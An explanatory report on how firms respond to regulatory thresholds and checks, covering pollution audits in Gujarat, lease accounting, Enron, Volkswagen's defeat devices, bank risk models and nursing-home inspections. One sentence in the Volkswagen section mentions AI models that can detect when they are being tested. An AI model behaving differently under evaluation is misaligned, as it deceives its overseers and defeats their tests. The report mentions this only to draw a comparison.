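The pattern of the reports is some evidence that they are accurate. A manager who invents numbers only to pass has little reason to report 33% of the limit every month, and even less reason to report a lower figure after another mill in the state is fined. False reports would probably cluster closer to the limit, as the Chinese cities' reports did. However, no independent team re-measured these mills' discharges, and a cautious cheat might report a low number to attract less attention.

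### Air that improved only where it failed the standard

Evidence from air regulation fits claim A better. The federal government sets a standard for PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across that can travel deep into the airways. From 1987 the annual average at every monitor had to stay below 50 micrograms per cubic metre. If one monitor exceeded the standard, the EPA could declare the whole county in "non-attainment". The county then had to submit a cleanup plan and could lose federal highway money if it did not carry it out.

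Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009), in *Measuring the Effects of the Clean Air Act Amendments on Ambient PM10*, tracked 1,912 monitors between 1990 and 2005. A county's non-attainment designation had no detectable effect on the average across all its monitors. But in non-attainment counties, PM10 fell by about 7.6 micrograms at monitors that had read above 50 the year before. At the other monitors in those counties, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.2, with a margin of error of about 1.4 either way. A follow-up on California, Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2011), in *The City-Level Effects of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, found that county-level designation explained none of the improvement in the 1990s, while city-level designation accounted for a 6% fall in PM10.

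Here officials are the ones who stop at the standard. A county's regulators avoid trouble by bringing their worst monitor under 50, so they concentrate on the area around it, and local air-quality managers told Auffhammer and his colleagues that they do this. The policy may be sensible, because early research on death rates suggested that a given cut in particles saves more lives where the air is dirtier, as in the example where harm grows with the square of the dust.

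It is also doubtful that improvement stopped sharply at 50. When Auffhammer and colleagues moved the cut-off between 10 and 75 micrograms, the estimated effect was small at low levels and grew steadily, with no jump at the legal limit. Readings at the cleaner monitors also fell in the early 1990s, in step with those in counties that met the standard, so the air there was improving for reasons unrelated to the designation. Part of the fall at the dirty monitors may be due to chance, because a monitor that has just had an unusually bad year tends to read lower the next year anyway. Readings at monitors above 50 fell by a similar 8.1 micrograms in counties that the EPA had *not* put in non-attainment. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute the drop in those counties to officials who wanted to avoid a designation, which is possible, but their data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

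### The fight over letting clean air get worse

Soon after Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA had to decide whether a state could let air that was cleaner than the national limit deteriorate until it reached that limit, for example from a pollution level of 20 to a limit of 50. Under one EPA regulation, state plans only had to keep pollution from exceeding the "secondary" standard, which protects things like crops, buildings and visibility. Four environmental groups, led by the Sierra Club, sued the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus.

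In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), Judge John Pratt of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the groups. The Act's first stated purpose was to "protect and enhance the quality of the Nation's air resources", which he read as forbidding deterioration even where the air was already pure. He called the first EPA regulation irreconcilable with a second, which said the national standards must not be taken to allow significant deterioration anywhere. He held the first invalid and barred the EPA from approving state plans that relied on it.

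In November 1972 the D.C. Circuit left the injunction in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* in place, and in 1973 the Supreme Court divided equally, which let the decision stand. Guilbert (1974), in *Up in Smoke*, accused the EPA of responding with delay and attrition, and thought that its proposed rules had got worse. The final rules, which the EPA said stemmed from the 1972 decision, sorted areas with clean air into classes. States could change an area's class, and the managers of national parks and forests could move their land to a cleaner one. In a later challenge to those rules, *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge J. Skelly Wright described them as covering places whose air was already cleaner than the national standards. Congress later wrote the programme into the Clean Air Act. The section, headed *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality*, is meant to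 protect health "notwithstanding attainment and maintenance of all national ambient air quality standards".

The court case was about what the rules allowed, so nobody had to prove that clean areas were drifting towards the standard. Judge Pratt relied on the risk of irreversible damage. Later PM10 readings show no such drift. Average levels fell by about 18% nationwide between 1990 and 2005, although most monitors had been well inside the limit from the start. But the programme against deterioration had been law for over a decade by then, so those readings cannot show what would have happened under the national standard alone.

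## Deals and products built to sit just inside a rule

A paper mill stays below its limit partly because it can't control each month's discharge exactly. A company writing a contract doesn't need that safety margin, because it can choose the terms in advance. If a rule depends on the rent in a lease, the company's accountants can set the rent to the dollar before anyone signs, and it won't fluctuate afterwards. The company can therefore aim for the limit itself.

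Accounting standards have included several *bright-line rules*, which set a precise cut-off and leave no room for judgement.

### A difference of $500 in the rent

A company that borrows money to buy a machine shows the machine and the loan on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. A company that rents the same machine for most of its useful life has taken on much the same obligation. Under the lease rule that the United States adopted in the 1970s, this second company could often leave the obligation off its balance sheet. The rule was Statement No. 13 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the body that writes US accounting standards. It treated a lease as a purchase, called a *capital lease*, if the lease met any one of four tests:

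- the company would own the asset at the end of the lease;
- the company could buy the asset at well below its expected value;
- the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's expected life;
- the minimum payments had a present value of at least 90% of the asset's value.

Present value is what future payments are worth today, after allowing for interest. Any other lease was an *operating lease*, which companies treated as ordinary rent, disclosing the future payments only in the notes to their accounts.

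Suppose a machine costs $1,000,000 and lasts eight years. A company leases it for five years, pays rent at the end of each year and has no right to buy it. The interest rate is 8%, and the company already has debts of $2,000,000 and shareholders' equity of $2,000,000.

| | First lease | Second lease |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per year | $225,160 | $225,661 |
| Present value of the rent | $899,000 | $901,000 |
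| Share of the machine's value | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Lease debt on the balance sheet | $0 | $901,000 |
| Total debt divided by equity | 1.00 | 1.45 |

An extra $501 a year would have added $901,000 to the company's reported debt. If the machine's owner insisted on the $501, the company could offer to pay it as a charge for heavy use, because payments that depended on use did not count towards the 90% threshold.

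In a 2005 report to the President and Congress, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, made nearly the same comparison, using 89% and 90%. They wrote that many companies structured their leases to get the treatment they wanted, with help from lawyers, banks, insurers and accountants. They called lease structuring "an industry unto itself" and said lease terms clustered just short of the thresholds.

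The figures in their report can't confirm the clustering, because they are company totals rather than the terms of individual leases. From the filings of 200 companies, the staff estimated that US listed companies had promised about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases, more than 25 times the amount under capital leases. That total includes ordinary rentals, such as a three-year lease on a shop, which would be operating leases under almost any definition. It measures how much the rule left off balance sheets, and nobody knows how much of it came from leases designed to stay just inside the rule.

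Evidence from when the rule came in is more useful. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the standards used in most other countries, reviewed the research in *Academic research on lease accounting* (2007). According to that review, Imhoff and Thomas (1988) took about 150 companies that had disclosed their leases before Statement 13 and estimated how much each would have had to put on its balance sheet if it had changed nothing. Capital leases fell sharply below that estimate, and operating leases replaced a substantial part of them. Imhoff and Thomas concluded that renegotiating a lease was a cheap way to avoid the effect of the rule. The companies also borrowed less relative to their equity, so some of the response was a real change in how they financed themselves.

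Companies had some reason to structure leases as operating leases. In a survey for the FASB, Abdel-khalik (1981) asked nearly 600 finance chiefs, loan officers, auditors and analysts to compare two almost identical companies, one with capital leases and one with operating leases. On average, almost every group thought the company with operating leases was more profitable and better able to pay its debts. This supports claim C, because respondents took the accounting category as information about the company's health. Share prices give less support, since the IASB staff found several studies in which the riskiness of companies' shares did not change when leases moved onto the balance sheet.

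Companies also had reasons to lease other than accounting. Heese, Shin and Wang (2023), in *Variable Leases under ASC 842*, cite work by Caskey and Ozel which found that finance, tax and practical needs drove companies' decisions to lease, with only weak evidence that the appearance of the accounts did. This is compatible with Imhoff and Thomas's finding, because a company may lease an aircraft for practical reasons and then adjust the rent slightly to get the accounting treatment it wants.

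### Three per cent from an outsider

Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in late 2001, relied on another such number. It made heavy use of *special-purpose entities*, companies set up to do one thing, such as hold an asset and borrow against it. If Enron controlled such an entity, the entity's debts belonged on Enron's balance sheet. Accounting guidance generally based control on votes, so a company could keep an entity it had set up off its books if an independent investor held the votes and had made a "substantive" investment. Accountants generally treated 3% of the entity's assets as substantive.

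An entity with $100 million of assets could therefore borrow $97 million, take $3 million from an outsider and stay off the sponsor's balance sheet, even if its founding documents had already fixed everything it would do. The sponsor had little reason to raise more than 3% from outsiders, because investors who bear the first losses want a high return.

Enron bought protection against a fall in the price of a technology share from one of its own entities. The entity would have to pay for any loss with Enron's shares, so the protection would fail if both share prices fell together. Enron's accounts still showed the investment as protected. According to the SEC staff's summary, a court-appointed examiner concluded that Enron would have reported debts of $22.1 billion in 2000, rather than $10.2 billion, without its structured deals and aggressive accounting.

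The 3% convention accounts for only part of that gap. Some of the deals were loans that Enron disguised as commodity trades, and others broke the accounting rules outright. Enron had to restate several years of accounts, partly because of an entity called Chewco. Hart Energy, a trade publisher, reported that the head of Enron's auditor, Andersen, attributed the error on a smaller entity to mistaken judgement, but said that on Chewco "our audit team was not provided critical information". Hiding information from an auditor is fraud or something close to it, and a vaguer rule would not obviously have prevented it. The FASB replaced the guidance on these entities after the scandal.

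### Finance chiefs with and without a number

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested whether precise standards encourage aggressive reporting, meaning reporting that flatters the company. In two experiments, they asked chief financial officers to make a reporting decision under either a more or a less precise standard. They also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts. The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. A strong audit committee reduced aggressive reporting only under the more precise standard.

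The finance chiefs also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard, the opposite of what defenders of precise rules would expect. One possible explanation is that finance chiefs can defend a decision by pointing to a numerical limit, and some will use that to go right up to the limit while others won't. Without a number, they have to imagine justifying the decision to an auditor or a court, and most may then choose the cautious answer.

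The experiments studied individuals who had no advisers. In practice, accountants who apply a vague standard for years may settle on a number of their own, which recreates a bright line. This had already happened with special-purpose entities, where accountants had come to read "substantive" as 3%.

### Heavier cars

Manufacturers can fit a product to a rule almost as exactly as lawyers can fit a contract to one. Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier classes of car. In a hypothetical version, cars of 1,000 to 1,199 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres on a litre of petrol, and cars of 1,200 to 1,399 kilograms must travel 16. A car that weighs 1,180 kilograms and travels 17 kilometres fails. If the maker adds 20 kilograms of equipment, the car moves into the heavier class and passes, even though it burns slightly more fuel and travels perhaps 16.8 kilometres.

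Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied ten years of data on the Japanese car market, during which the fuel-economy rules changed twice. They found that cars had become heavier in response to the rules, with many bunched at the weights where the target drops. An earlier draft of the paper reported that 10% of vehicles bunched at these points. E2e, an energy-economics research group, explains in its summary of the work that makers had little reason to add weight beyond a threshold because the target drops only at certain weights.

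Weight is harder to fake than the fuel-economy ratings that Sallee and Slemrod studied, so the Japanese cars actually got heavier. In the draft, Ito and Sallee estimate that the added weight causes about $1,500 of harm to other people per affected car, for example in crashes. The total across the market is about $700 million a year. Chip designers have similarly responded to American export limits by building processors that fall just under them.

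The Japanese rule is a particularly bad case because a carmaker can meet its fuel target by adding weight instead of cutting fuel use. With one target for all weights, adding weight would only make the target harder to meet. But a single target would be hardest on makers of large cars, so a government might have reason to prefer weight classes.

### Banks that stay small

Some rules apply only to firms above a certain size, and a firm can avoid them by staying below it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected American banks with more than $10 billion of assets to annual stress tests, examinations by a consumer regulator and a cap on the fees they earn from card payments, as described in *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the stress tests to $250 billion.

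Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, estimated the cost of these rules from the number of banks that keep their assets just under the thresholds. Crossing $10 billion cost a bank the equivalent of a 0.41% tax on its annual profits, and crossing $50 billion added a further 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. According to a Columbia Business School summary, banks did not bunch below the thresholds before the Act, or at round numbers with no legal meaning, such as $20 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern.

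A 1990s reform of the Community Reinvestment Act placed greater demands on banks with more than $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes significant bunching of banks below that threshold from 1996 to 2004 and none from 1986 to 1993.

A bank can't control its assets exactly, because customers deposit and withdraw money, but it can lend less. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just under the thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly than others. So even a cost of less than half a percent of profits was enough to change how banks grew. This bears on claim A only indirectly, because a bank at $9.9 billion has avoided the stricter rules altogether, and its behaviour doesn't show whether banks above the line do more than those rules require.

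### In defence of the precise line

Precise rules are easy to enforce. An auditor can check the 90% test with a calculator, and a company at 93% gains nothing by hiring an expert to dispute the result. The SEC staff wanted the rule changed but conceded that most leases were easy to classify. They also called Statement 13 a significant improvement over earlier practice, when companies rarely if ever had to put a lease on the balance sheet. They thought the rule would have had a better reputation if companies had kept writing the kinds of leases that existed when the FASB drafted it.

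Critics answer that a precise rule weakens the auditor. *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* (2009) reports that many people involved in financial reporting argue that principles-based standards would strengthen auditors against pressure from clients. Under the 90% test, an auditor who thinks an 89.9% lease is a disguised purchase has no grounds to object. Both sides may be right, since the threshold helps an auditor whose client is at 93% but hurts one whose client is at 89.9%. Which effect matters more depends on how many clients can get from 93% to 89.9%, and with leases nearly all of them could.

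### After the lease rule changed

The FASB issued a new lease standard in 2016, and listed companies began to apply it around the start of 2019. It puts nearly all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, including the one at 89.9%. Erickson, Lindsey and Talakai (2025), in *The Valuation Differences between Operating and Finance Lease Liabilities in US Firms*, note that the old tests effectively survive but now only determine which of two kinds of lease a company reports. The IASB made a similar change, and its *Review of academic literature* (2025) cites a study of 74 European companies in tourism-related industries, whose reported liabilities rose by an average of 31% when they adopted the new rule.

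The American lease accounting standard still leaves out leases of 12 months or less and payments that vary with use or sales. In *New Accounting Reg Will Lead to Shorter Lease Terms* (2019), a property-trade article, a manager at the accounting firm RSM pointed out that companies could avoid the new bookkeeping entirely by moving to short leases.

Among the studies in the IASB review, Yoon (2022) found that at American companies that leased heavily or had little debt, short-term and variable payments rose from 9% of rental costs in 2018 to 24% in 2019. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin (2025) found that companies whose borrowing costs depend on their debt levels cut the length of new operating leases by 22%.

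Part of the shift towards variable payments may be better bookkeeping. In their 2023 draft, Heese and colleagues argued that companies had counted some variable payments as fixed by mistake and corrected this while preparing for the new rule. If companies had been hiding debt, those in financial trouble should have shifted the most, but they did not. In the published version, *Variable leases under ASC 842*, however, they took the figures to suggest that companies had substituted variable leases for operating ones. They still think the payments vary less than the label "variable" implies. In the draft, a 1% rise in a company's revenue went with a rise of only 0.15% in its variable lease costs. Counting these payments as debt would add about 7% to the average company's total debt.

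Other companies responded by changing what they owned or owed. *Leasing Loses Altitude While Ownership Takes Off* (Li and Venkatachalam, 2024) found that listed airlines cut their use of operating leases by seven to ten percentage points relative to private airlines, and bought aircraft instead. The listed airlines lost some flexibility and flew with more idle capacity. *Capital Structure Effects Associated with the New Lease Accounting Standard* (Ferreira, Landsman and Rountree, 2024) found that affected companies reduced their other debts by 7% to 10% relative to unaffected ones.

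The 12-month limit is as precise as the 90% limit was, but companies have to give up more to stay within it. A company that cut its rent from $225,661 to $225,160 gave up nothing, whereas a retailer that signs for 12 months instead of ten years may lose the shop. That risk probably explains why many companies kept their long leases and reported the debt.

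## Audits, tests and risk models that report a pass

A regulator usually can't see pollution or financial risk directly. It sees a number from an auditor, a laboratory or a computer model, and decides on that basis whom to punish. In the lease cases, companies changed the contract to get the number they wanted. A firm can also leave everything as it is and change only how somebody arrives at the number. The reported figure is then

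r = x − d

where x is what the plant really emits and d is the part that never reaches the report. The rule requires r to be no higher than the limit L. A plant over the limit can lower x by cleaning its exhaust, or raise d by finding a lenient auditor, and the second is often far cheaper. Suppose a plant emits 200 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of exhaust, the limit is 150, and its auditor writes down 145. If the government tightens the limit to 120, the auditor writes down 115 and the plant still emits 200.

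### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm.

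Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At these prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

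The economists worked with the board on all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use these private auditors. They randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. For the 233 they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
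- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, where the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the two sets of readings at those plants looked like this:

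| Reading compared with the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| Between 75% and 100% | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

The back-checks rule out both that plants were aiming for the limit and that the board had set it where most plants already were, either of which might have explained the huge spike just inside the limit in the auditors' reports. Auditors apparently preferred a narrow pass because it looked less suspicious than a wide one. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document a very clean chimney, so some clean plants looked dirtier on paper than they were.

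Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limit. Auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher, which Duflo and colleagues count as 29% of readings falsely reported as a pass. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of particulate readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

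### Cleaner plants, but hardly more of them within the limit

About six months after the last audit, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams a litre, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams a litre, more than the limit of 30. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

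A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and their other readings were also high.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pollution fell among roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings and hardly changed among the rest. The board's own records suggest that this is because its response depended on how far a plant exceeded the limit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant over the limit but below 1.5 times it, compared with over 70% of cases where they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits therefore mattered most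 to plants far over the limit, which cut their pollution enough to stand out less but not necessarily enough to comply.

The case is weaker evidence for claim C, because nobody in Gujarat seems to have taken a pass as proof of clean air. The board thought the old reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

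### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't show the effect of each change separately, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes one at a time, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor with a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient if the plant can choose someone else next year. Without back-checks, auditors would probably have kept any extra pay instead of spending it on better audits.

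Reported pollution at plants in the new system drifted down through 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. There was no such jump at the other plants. This is some evidence that the pay change affected the reports, but the comparison isn't randomised, and anything else that changed that January for plants in the new system could also explain the jump. There were also signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants.

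The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers concede that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to the researchers' summary for the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute.

### More inspections, and a market for dust

In a parallel experiment, the team roughly doubled official inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four, but this had much less effect. An early analysis in Duflo and colleagues' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found that inspectors cited these plants for more violations but that pollution did not fall significantly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found only a slight increase in compliance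 and attributed this to poor targeting, because the extra visits went to plants at random. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The paper estimated that inspections targeted in this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which the board had plants around Surat install monitors that measured particulates continuously. The trial found no effect on emissions from the monitors alone. The law allowed penalties only on the basis of samples taken in person, so a plant could not be penalised for a bad reading from a monitor.

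The monitors became useful when their readings affected how much plants paid. From 2019 the board randomly placed 162 of 318 coal-burning plants in an emissions market and kept the other 156 under the old rules. Each plant in the market needed a permit for every kilogram of particulates its monitor recorded, and could buy or sell permits. If a plant had too few, the board deducted a fine of twice the highest permit price from a deposit the plant had paid in advance. Emissions from plants in the market fell by 20% to 30% compared with the other plants.

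Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the ordinary limit before the market began. Those two rates measure different things, because a dirty plant can comply in the market by buying permits. The fall in emissions is stronger evidence, but better enforcement accounts for only part of it, because the market's cap turned out to be stricter than the ordinary rules and the board tightened it further.

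Plants could still avoid a bad reading by reporting none. Monitors often stopped sending data, and factories blamed their internet connections. The board then began to fill each gap with a high pollution value, and "suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," according to Greenstone, as quoted by Think Global Health.

India's national rules have taken up only part of this. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They call for random assignment of auditors, but they also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. They leave the audit fee and payment method to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of powers could undermine the auditors' credibility. If owners end up choosing and paying the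 new auditors, those auditors will have much the same incentives as the old ones in Gujarat.

### Cars that were cleaner in the laboratory

Until 2017, the official fuel and carbon dioxide figures for new cars in Europe came from a 20-minute laboratory test, run mostly at low speeds. *From Laboratory to Road*, a 2019 report by the research group International Council on Clean Transportation, compared these figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. Cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017.

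Over the same years, the official average CO2 emissions of new cars in the European Union fell from about 170 grams a kilometre to about 119, a drop of 30%. Adding back the two gaps gives road figures of about 184 and 165 grams, a drop of only 10%, so roughly two thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

Much of this was legal. Makers could test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, with a fully charged battery and the air conditioning off. They also added stop-start systems, which save more fuel in a test with long spells of idling than on a motorway. A gap of 8% may simply reflect how poorly a short test represents real driving. A fivefold increase is harder to explain that way, since driving changed far less.

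In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The cars controlled their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, during a test but emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy the year before by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring instruments. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. Developers of AI models face a related problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

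Several other makers reduced exhaust treatment in cool weather and said this protected the engine, for which European law allowed a narrow exception. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice rejected one such design, which worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C, partly because the exception would have applied for most of the year in much of Europe. The EU had added a road test for nitrogen oxides in 2017, but at first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

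### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the older international rules, the minimum for most loans to companies was 8% of the loan. The Basel II agreement, which European countries applied from 2007, let a bank with an approved model base the minimum on its own estimate of how likely each borrower was to default. For a €100 million loan to a large company, using the standard assumptions of two and a half years and a 45% loss on default, the formula gives:

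| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | €4.0 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

A bank that reports a 0.5% annual probability of default when the true figure is 1% needs a quarter less capital, and the understatement is hard to detect. With 200 such borrowers, the bank should expect two defaults a year instead of the one its estimate implies. But in about 40% of years, it will have no more than one default by chance.

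Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) looked for understated risk in German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks moved their loans in stages to a system based on their own risk models, so the old and new systems ran side by side. The banks reported lower default risks for loans under the new system, but these loans defaulted more often than the models predicted. The understatement was larger at banks that had more to gain from it. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew the real risk.

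Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found something similar for the shares, bonds and other assets that banks trade, in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*. A bank reports the *value at risk* of these assets, which is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If it reports honestly, its losses should exceed that figure two or three times a year. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the capital requirement was three times the reported figure, and the multiplier rose if losses exceeded the figure five or more times in a year.

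Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, so it should hold three times that, $300 million, in capital. If it reports $80 million, it holds only $240 million. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the reported figure about eight times a year. Eight such losses raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to $300 million. This happens only after the losses have occurred, and a bank that is short of capital may welcome the delay. Begley and colleagues found that a fall in a bank's equity led to more of these excess losses in the next quarter, and that understatement was worst when the financial system was under stress.

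### Fraud, optimisation and honest mistakes

Volkswagen's software and the fabricated audit readings were fraud. Testing a car with a full battery was lawful optimisation. Honest error can also make reported results differ from actual ones, because any model of default risk will be wrong in some years and may be badly wrong in a crisis.

The remedy depends on the cause of the misleading pass. Prosecutors can deal with fraud, but they have no case against a car maker that followed the test procedure, so the regulator has to change the test. For honest error, the regulator needs a better model or a larger margin of safety.

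Researchers can seldom observe intent, but they can look for patterns in the errors. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shouldn't grow with the money at stake. The German banks' errors leaned to one side and grew with the money at stake. The Gujarat auditors understated pollution on average, and the same audit firms became more accurate when the plants they audited no longer paid them.

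Errors and incentives can also combine to understate risk. In January 2012 an office of JPMorgan Chase that was exceeding its risk limit adopted a new model, which cut its reported value at risk by about half. The bank's inquiry later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The office went on to lose about $6 billion. The spreadsheet mistake may well have been honest, but staff had been pressing for approval of a model that would give a lower figure, and people check a result less carefully when it is the one they wanted.

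### Strong evidence for claim B, little for claim A

The evidence for claim B, that effort goes into passing the check, is strong here, and in Gujarat it comes from a randomised experiment. The experiment also shows that this is not inevitable, because four changes to how auditors got their work and pay removed most of the false passes, even though the plants, the limit and some of the auditors were the same in both systems.

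Claim A is about what firms actually emit or risk, and these cases provide little evidence about that. Only 19% of the particulate back-checks at Gujarat's ordinary plants were just inside the limit, while 59% were over it, and Volkswagen's cars emitted many times their limit. Firms over the limit had not relaxed down to the minimum standard, because they had never met it. Their false passes hid this, and without a rule they would probably have polluted at least as much.

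The experiment could not show whether the limit had made clean plants careless, because every plant in both groups had the same limit. The cleaner plants did not react to honest audits, whereas American paper mills already well inside their permits cut their discharges further when the state fined a neighbour. Those mills had reason to worry about exceeding their limits by a little, but in Gujarat the board seldom used its harshest penalties on plants that did so.

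## Ritual compliance in nursing-home inspection

A firm can pass inspection with records that are accurate but worthless, as well as with false ones like the readings the auditors in Gujarat wrote down. Inspectors made the managers of a nursing home in a large American city add goals to residents' care plans, which set out what each resident needs and how staff will provide it. One resident's goal was "Will not put food items in purse 3 of 7 days in week". Another's was to smoke in the room on only three days a week. In the same home, staff had not learned how to resuscitate a patient, and for three weeks many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at eight in the morning instead of eight in the evening.

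*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a study of nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia, describes staff who follow the approved procedures but lose sight of the goal of good care. Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, an idea they take from the sociologist Robert Merton, who classified people by whether they accept a society's goals and whether they accept its approved ways of reaching them. Under this scheme, a home that wants good care and follows the rules conforms, one that wants good care but finds its own way to provide it innovates, and one with no interest in either has retreated.

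The three researchers visited homes between 1987 and 2006. They watched all or much of 157 inspection visits, including 52 in the United States and 69 in Australia, and interviewed 162 American inspectors. In Australia they also surveyed the managers of 410 randomly chosen homes, with a 96% response rate, and sent their own nurses to rate another 50 homes alongside the government's inspectors.

### Good records and bad care

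Braithwaite and colleagues list ten kinds of ritualism, which often overlap. The best documented is getting the paperwork right and the care wrong. They cite three American studies in which researchers compared what staff had recorded with what happened to the residents:

| What the records showed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Staff repositioned 95% of residents at risk of pressure sores every two hours | 78% of the residents went more than three hours without being moved |
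| Some incontinent residents were on a schedule of help with using the toilet | These residents reported no more help than residents without a schedule |
| Staff released residents' physical restraints every two hours | In most cases an invisible mark on the knot showed that nobody had untied it |

The toileting study, which covered 779 residents in 30 homes, also found that the residents who got the most help were more likely to be able to stand unaided, so staff seem to have helped those who were easiest to help.

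These comparisons work like the back-checks in Gujarat and are the book's strongest evidence for claim B, that effort goes into passing the check. They don't show why the records were wrong. An aide with too many residents may tick the box because there is no time to do the work, and would neglect some residents even if there were no box.

Some nursing homes kept care records only to show inspectors. In a Chicago home, inspectors asked what use the care plans were if the care staff couldn't access them, and a nurse replied that they were there to show the state. In New South Wales in 1988, staff at one home wrote care plans for 105 residents between a state inspection on a Friday and a federal one they expected on Monday. Researchers also saw managers bring in extra staff, flowers and pets when they knew inspectors were coming. The researchers once arrived half an hour early for an inspection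 in Sydney and found staff spraying fragrance through the building to hide the smell of urine.

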